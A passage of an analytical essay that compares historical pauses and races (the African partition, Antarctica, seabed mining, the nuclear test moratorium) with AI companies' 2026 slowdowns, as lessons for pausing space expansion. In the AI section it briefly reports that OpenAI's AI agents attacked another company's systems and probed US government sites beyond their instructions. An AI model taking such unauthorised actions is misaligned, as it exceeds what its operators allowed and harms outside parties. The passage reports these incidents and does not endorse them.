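The same fear for the Nile brought Britain and France close to war four years later. Egypt had once ruled the Sudan but lost it to a religious revolt. According to The Spectator, Lord Salisbury, by then prime minister, said in 1896 that Egypt would not be secure until the Egyptian flag flew over Khartoum. France meanwhile sent Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand across Africa from the west to reach the Nile first.

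Marchand arrived at Fashoda, a ruined fort on the upper Nile, on 10 July 1898 with 132 soldiers. General Herbert Kitchener arrived about ten weeks later with 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops, after defeating the Sudanese state near Khartoum. The French argued that Egypt had abandoned the region and that it therefore belonged to whoever occupied it. The British answered that Egypt's rights had survived and that Kitchener's victory had restored them. The Berlin rules could not settle the dispute because they applied only to coasts.

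Neither commander opened fire, but their governments prepared for war. France had the weaker navy and a political crisis at home, and it ordered Marchand to leave in November. The next year the two countries agreed on a boundary that kept France out of the Nile valley.

Marchand had arrived first and occupied the fort, but France lost it because Britain could bring eleven times as many soldiers there and a stronger fleet to any wider war. This fits Haddock's remark about the American frontier that first possession works only where somebody can enforce it. A probe that reached an asteroid first would give its owner little if a rival could arrive soon afterwards with much greater force.

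### Fear, profit or events in Africa

Historians have proposed many causes for the partition. Craven cites a survey by John MacKenzie, which includes capitalism, the search for markets and raw materials, diplomacy, nationalism and new technology. The English economist J. A. Hobson blamed investors who wanted outlets for their surplus capital. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that British ministers acted mainly to protect the route to India, after local crises threatened it.

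Each account fits some of the cases. Leopold wanted profit and prestige, and believed that Belgium's economy depended on overseas markets. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 because nationalists there seemed to threaten the Suez Canal and because it feared that France would take over. In Uganda, the rulers of Buganda helped the British subdue neighbouring kingdoms and got a favoured position in return. Technology explains why conquest became possible, but not why Bismarck wanted land he thought was probably useless.

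The cause of the scramble matters for a pause, because governments that claim land only out of fear that rivals will claim it first are in an assurance game and could agree to wait. But in the Congo, Leopold's ambitions and exaggerated reports of the region's wealth drew in France and Portugal, so a few eager claimants may be enough to frighten the rest into joining them.

### Whether a claim could wait

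The African record gives some support to the idea that a state can claim resources now and decide how to use them later, because occupation rules rarely forced anyone to use land early. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers often claimed land in the interior without showing that they occupied it. Portugal did not control Angola until well into the twentieth century, and Britain did not defeat the Igbo of southern Nigeria until 1910. In *Imperialism*, Hobson complained of obscure "paper" partitions and of the vague terms by which a no-man's-land gradually became a protectorate.

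Pressure to use the land came from other directions. Companies ran out of money and asked their governments to step in, and missionaries wanted protection. Rivals also watched for weakness, so leaving a claim idle was fairly safe for a strong power but risky for a weak one. The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury's Speech* described Portugal as a dying power on whose estate others cast "many hungry eyes", and added that Britain already had first refusal on Delagoa Bay, in today's Mozambique.

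Most of the first borders did not last. Paine and colleagues traced all 107 borders on the final colonial map of about 1960 back to their origins:

| Year | Interior claimed by Europeans | Borders drawn at least once | Borders in final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

Who ruled which region of Africa was largely settled by about 1900, but an early division need not fix every detail. Half of the borders did not take their final form until 1908 or later, and large territories changed hands 21 times in the twentieth century. Uganda lost about 84,000 square kilometres to Kenya in 1902 and another 37,000 in 1926. Many of these changes only moved land between two colonies of the same empire, and others were bargains between powers that already had colonies, or spoils of the First World War. When African countries became independent,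 their leaders mostly kept the colonial borders.

### What latecomers lost

Between 1887 and 1902, European powers claimed between 4 and 5 percent of Africa's interior each year. If one power had stood aside for a year, its rivals would have claimed about 6 percent of the land that was unclaimed in 1887. If it had stood aside for all fifteen years, they would have claimed nearly seven-eighths of that land.

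Germany shows that a late start could still succeed. It claimed its first African colonies in 1884, centuries after Portugal set up its first trading posts there, and within about a year it had claimed territory in both West and East Africa. European states had not yet claimed all of the interior. Germany lost all of these colonies in the First World War, so moving quickly in the 1880s gained it about thirty years of possession.

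Italy came later and did worse. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Italy had to go to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1911 to take Libya. Italy later gained more land from its allies as a reward for joining their side in the First World War.

Seven of the fourteen powers at Berlin, among them the United States, Russia and Austria-Hungary, took no land in the scramble. This did not make them poor or defenceless, and by 1914 the United States had the largest economy in the world. Colonies could even be a financial burden. Chamberlain, who favoured expansion, told Parliament that Algeria still cost France large sums every year.

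But an early lead in space might enable a country to overwhelm everyone else, which owning African land or a farm in Oklahoma did not. A country that missed the division of the solar system could therefore lose far more than Sweden did by missing the division of Africa.

### The people who already lived there

Africans possessed the land first, and the powers at the Berlin Conference divided it without them. In the week before the powers ratified its Act, the Lagos Observer wrote that the world had perhaps "never witnessed a robbery on so large a scale" (African Arguments, *A robbery on so large a scale*, 2024). A race to claim space could waste resources and concentrate power, but it would not take anyone's home if space is uninhabited.

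Africa's inhabitants also affected how the race went. African resistance slowed the conquest, in some places by decades. African rulers signed the treaties and supplied the information on which Europeans based their claims, and Paine and colleagues find that existing political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly shaped 62 percent of the later borders. Claimants in space would meet no resistance from inhabitants, so they could take possession much faster. They would also have no rulers to sign treaties with and no existing frontiers to help them agree on borders, though they might use orbits or distances from a star instead.

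A country considering a pause may learn more from the Africans' position than from that of the European powers that joined the scramble late. African societies were not pausing, but European weapons and medicine improved faster than theirs, and within about twenty years most of them lost land they had defended for centuries. Ethiopia was the main exception. Its emperor, Menelik II, defeated the Italians at Adwa, kept his country independent and, in 1907, gained about 225,000 square kilometres from British East Africa.

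## Whether rivals have ever agreed to wait, and kept to it

European governments held back in Africa for decades without any agreement, but their restraint collapsed once conquest became easier. Since then, rival states have explicitly agreed to hold off on pursuing territory in Antarctica, mining the deep seabed and testing nuclear weapons. In 2026, AI companies began to discuss slowing down too. In each of these halts, somebody gave up a possible gain that a rival might take, though none was meant to allow time for moral reflection.

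### Antarctica, where claims are frozen

By the 1940s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but they recognised nobody else's claims and reserved the right to make their own.

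These countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim, and none has to recognise anyone else's. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. If a claimant stayed away for fifty years while a rival built ten bases on the same land, each would have the same legal position it had in 1959.

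Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a country gains no title by arriving first or staying longest. In Oklahoma, by contrast, settlers had to live on their land to keep it, and in Africa governments at least had to show a treaty with a local ruler.

Any signatory could break the treaty by fortifying a base or announcing a new claim. To guard against this, the main members may send observers to any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica at any time, and may fly over any part of it. American observers were visiting Soviet stations by 1964, when no such inspections took place in either country's own territory.

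The freeze has not ended all rivalry. Countries that joined the treaty later get a vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a station, so countries compete for influence this way. Some have also continued to act as if occupation mattered. In late 1977, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent.

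The Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. In 1977 its members agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. Australia and France then refused to ratify the convention. In 1991 the members signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

This ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. From that year, any voting member can call a conference to review it. Three-quarters of the voting members, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, would have to ratify any change the conference adopted, and the ban could not end unless binding rules on mining replaced it. If a change was still not in force three years after the conference adopted it, a country could withdraw from the protocol with two years' notice. Having no expiry date avoids the problem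 of rivals preparing to race on the day a ban ends.

The freeze on Antarctic claims has held for more than 65 years. It survived the Falklands War of 1982, when two of the claimants fought just north of the treaty area. But the temptation to break it has been weak, because nobody has found a mineral deposit that would pay for mining through ice about two kilometres thick. Antarctic fish and krill were already profitable, and instead of agreeing to wait, the members set up a commission in 1980 to limit catches. China and Russia have for years blocked its proposals for large new protected areas.

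### The deep seabed and a power outside the treaty

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1969 the UN General Assembly asked states not to mine the seabed beyond national waters until an international regime was in place. The United States and other industrial countries voted against the resolution. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established the regime, declaring these minerals the common heritage of mankind and putting an International Seabed Authority in charge of them.

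The Convention allowed mining only with the Authority's approval. Because the Authority has been slow to write the rules for commercial mining, there has been a long pause.

Companies and states can reserve sites while they wait. A contractor backed by a member state gets the exclusive right to explore a site and priority if mining begins. In the original scheme, an applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then kept one part for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Since the applicant did not know which part it would get, it had no reason to make one better than the other. Asteroids could be divided the same way.

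The United States was the obvious potential defector. In 1980, Congress passed a law that allowed American companies to mine the international seabed under national licences. The law disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed, as the 2015 American law on space mining does for celestial bodies. In 1994, other countries rewrote the mining rules to meet American objections, dropping limits on production and the duty to share technology, but the United States has never ratified the Convention.

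For three decades this mattered little, because metal prices were too low to justify mining at depths of four or five kilometres. That changed as demand for battery metals grew and governments began to worry about China's dominance in processing them. In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

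In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. China called the American move a breach of international law, and the Authority's council asked its experts to examine whether any of its contractors had broken their obligations. The council ended its 2025 session without adopting a mining code. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, finished a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. By then, nobody had mined the international seabed commercially.

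The pressure to end the pause came from a company inside the regime as well as a state outside it. The company already held exploration rights through the Authority but could not earn anything until the Authority finished its rules, so it turned to a government that would let it begin sooner. The Imperial British East Africa Company could not afford to wait in Uganda either. Firms that had raised money to mine asteroids might face the same difficulty if a pause in space made them leave their claims unused for decades.

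Mining ships are easy to see because they must stay at sea for months, but observers can mistake their purpose. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine using a ship it had passed off as a seabed mining vessel. Stone's suggestion that someone might disguise work on a Dyson swarm as ordinary asteroid mining has a precedent in this case.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. They did this without a treaty. Each had announced that it would stop, and the United States at first offered to do so for one year.

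All three hurried to test before the halt. Together they exploded more than 100 devices in 1958, more than in any earlier year. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests after the talks opened, the second on 3 November.

France, which was still developing its first bomb, took no part in the moratorium and tested in the Sahara in February 1960. The Soviet Union later cited the French tests as one reason for resuming its own.

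Fallout made nuclear tests in the air easy for other countries to detect, but small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1958, Western and Soviet experts proposed a network of about 180 monitoring stations. American scientists then worked out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker shock, so a country might be able to test secretly despite the network. The two sides never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year.

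They also had no agreed definition of a test. In 1960 and 1961, American scientists at Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Their government did not count these as tests. An agreement to pause space settlement could face a similar dispute over whether a telescope with an engine was a research mission or a prototype colony ship.

At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. Both sides still refrained for another 20 months. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled objecting that this would benefit the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and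 exploded a bomb on 1 September. Within about two months it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

The halt had lasted nearly 34 months. Other countries could detect the Soviet tests that ended it, but they had not seen the preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere. It could tolerate that delay because it had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, by later estimates. A country without that lead might never have caught up, even if it had detected the tests.

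In 1963 the same three powers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which they could not reliably monitor, and they carried out hundreds more. The treaty lasted much longer than the moratorium but restricted testing much less.

Later informal halts have lasted longer. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and as of 2025 Russia, Britain and the United States were not known to have resumed. By the 1990s they had reliable designs and increasingly good computer simulations, so another explosion would have taught them less than in 1958. This fits the arms race models, which imply that restraint becomes easier once breakthroughs are rare. A worldwide network of sensors had also made cheating harder.

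### AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

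OpenAI halted development of its models that month after its AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It paused training again in September because agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. It stopped both times in response to its own accidents, and no rival had promised to stop in return.

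Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had meanwhile called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they could verify its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
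- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei thought parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support, and he had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

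The suit shows how awkward it is for companies to coordinate a pause. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, because customers usually suffer when they do. A firm can slow down alone without breaking that law, but then its rivals gain on it. States don't face this obstacle because they can make a treaty without anyone's permission.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pause was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that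 make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic stopped only one kind of work for six weeks. If it had stopped all work, it would have lost half of a three-month lead over a rival. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. The effect is small because the company's researchers can keep improving its methods and use them in the later training run. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

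Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated that a 14-day wait, if companies observed it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from one family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

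Häggström, who had objected to Bostrom's paper on timing, had earlier compared the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended this position with an example in which AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it, and 60 percent if anyone else does. The careful company would then make things worse by stopping alone. Every company can reason this way about itself, though they can't all be right. This resembles the arms race model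 in which each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot do it without an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China then refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

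### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits rather than dates. On 21 September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards. Two months later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

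Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

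Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's figures for pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore move its computing power to that stage and keep building stronger models.

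The nuclear powers could monitor explosions in the air but not small ones underground, and after 1963 they tested underground. If AI companies agreed to limit only what they could easily measure, they would probably shift their efforts to work that is harder to measure.

Outsiders also have few ways to verify Anthropic's delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a false announcement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which might eventually settle such doubts better than relying on whistleblowers.

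There is no sign that any rival slowed down because Anthropic did. OpenAI proposed limits in response that day but did not announce a matching delay. The United States has agreed with China to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

Another difference from the long reflection is that the companies' halts and delays were for safety and security. Amodei wrote that a slower pace would give society more time for public deliberation about how to use AI, but nobody proposed to stop until people had worked out what was valuable. In Ord's terms, these halts and delays are part of the effort to reach existential security, which comes before the reflection.

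### Why some of the waits lasted

The four cases differ in what a country or company could gain by breaking the halt and how soon its rivals would know.

| Case | What stopped | Who could defect | How rivals could check | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | New claims, and later mining | Any member, above all the claimants and the two superpowers | Inspections and flights over any area | More than 65 years |
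| Deep seabed | Commercial mining without international approval | States outside the Convention, above all the United States | Watching ships and permits | About 30 years before the American challenge of 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | Test explosions | The three powers, with France outside the halt | Fallout and seismic sensors, but weak for small underground tests | Nearly 34 months |
| AI | Training at OpenAI, and one pretraining run at Anthropic | Each company, with rivals free to continue | Mostly company statements | Weeks at a time |

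The long waits were for resources that were not yet profitable. Antarctic minerals still aren't, and companies began pressing to mine the seabed when they thought they could make money there. By contrast, nuclear tests improved weapons immediately, and better AI models bring in revenue within months. Antarctic fishing is the most useful comparison, because the same countries that agreed to wait on the region's minerals, which nobody could yet exploit, kept fishing there.

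Making violations visible seems to help, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961. It tested openly because it had decided the tests were worth the reaction. In Antarctica, inspections probably reassured governments that nobody was building a missile base, but they have never had to deter a country that stood to gain a great deal by breaking the agreement.

Antarctica is also the only case in which rivals fully preserved their claims while they waited. Seabed contractors have priority at their sites, but the United States got no sites under a convention it had not joined. A power that skips a nuclear test gets no right to a better weapon later, and Anthropic has no guaranteed share of the market for the model it delayed. Preserving claims may therefore be an important reason the wait in Antarctica succeeded. But the claims there have never been worth much,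 so it is unclear how much of the success came from preserving them and how much from the lack of profit.

A space treaty could copy Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty now, while mining asteroids is about as unprofitable as mining Antarctica was in 1959. Under it, nothing anyone did during the pause would create or strengthen a property right. This would remove the reason to claim territory early, but not the reason to build a Dyson swarm, because the builder would have the energy even if nobody recognised their ownership. The treaty would have to ban large-scale use as well as claims, and the ban would have to hold after AI had suddenly made that use enormously profitable. None of these agreements has survived a change of that kind. Even the Antarctic freeze on claims has so far lasted less than a hundredth of the 10,000 years that MacAskill once suggested for the reflection.
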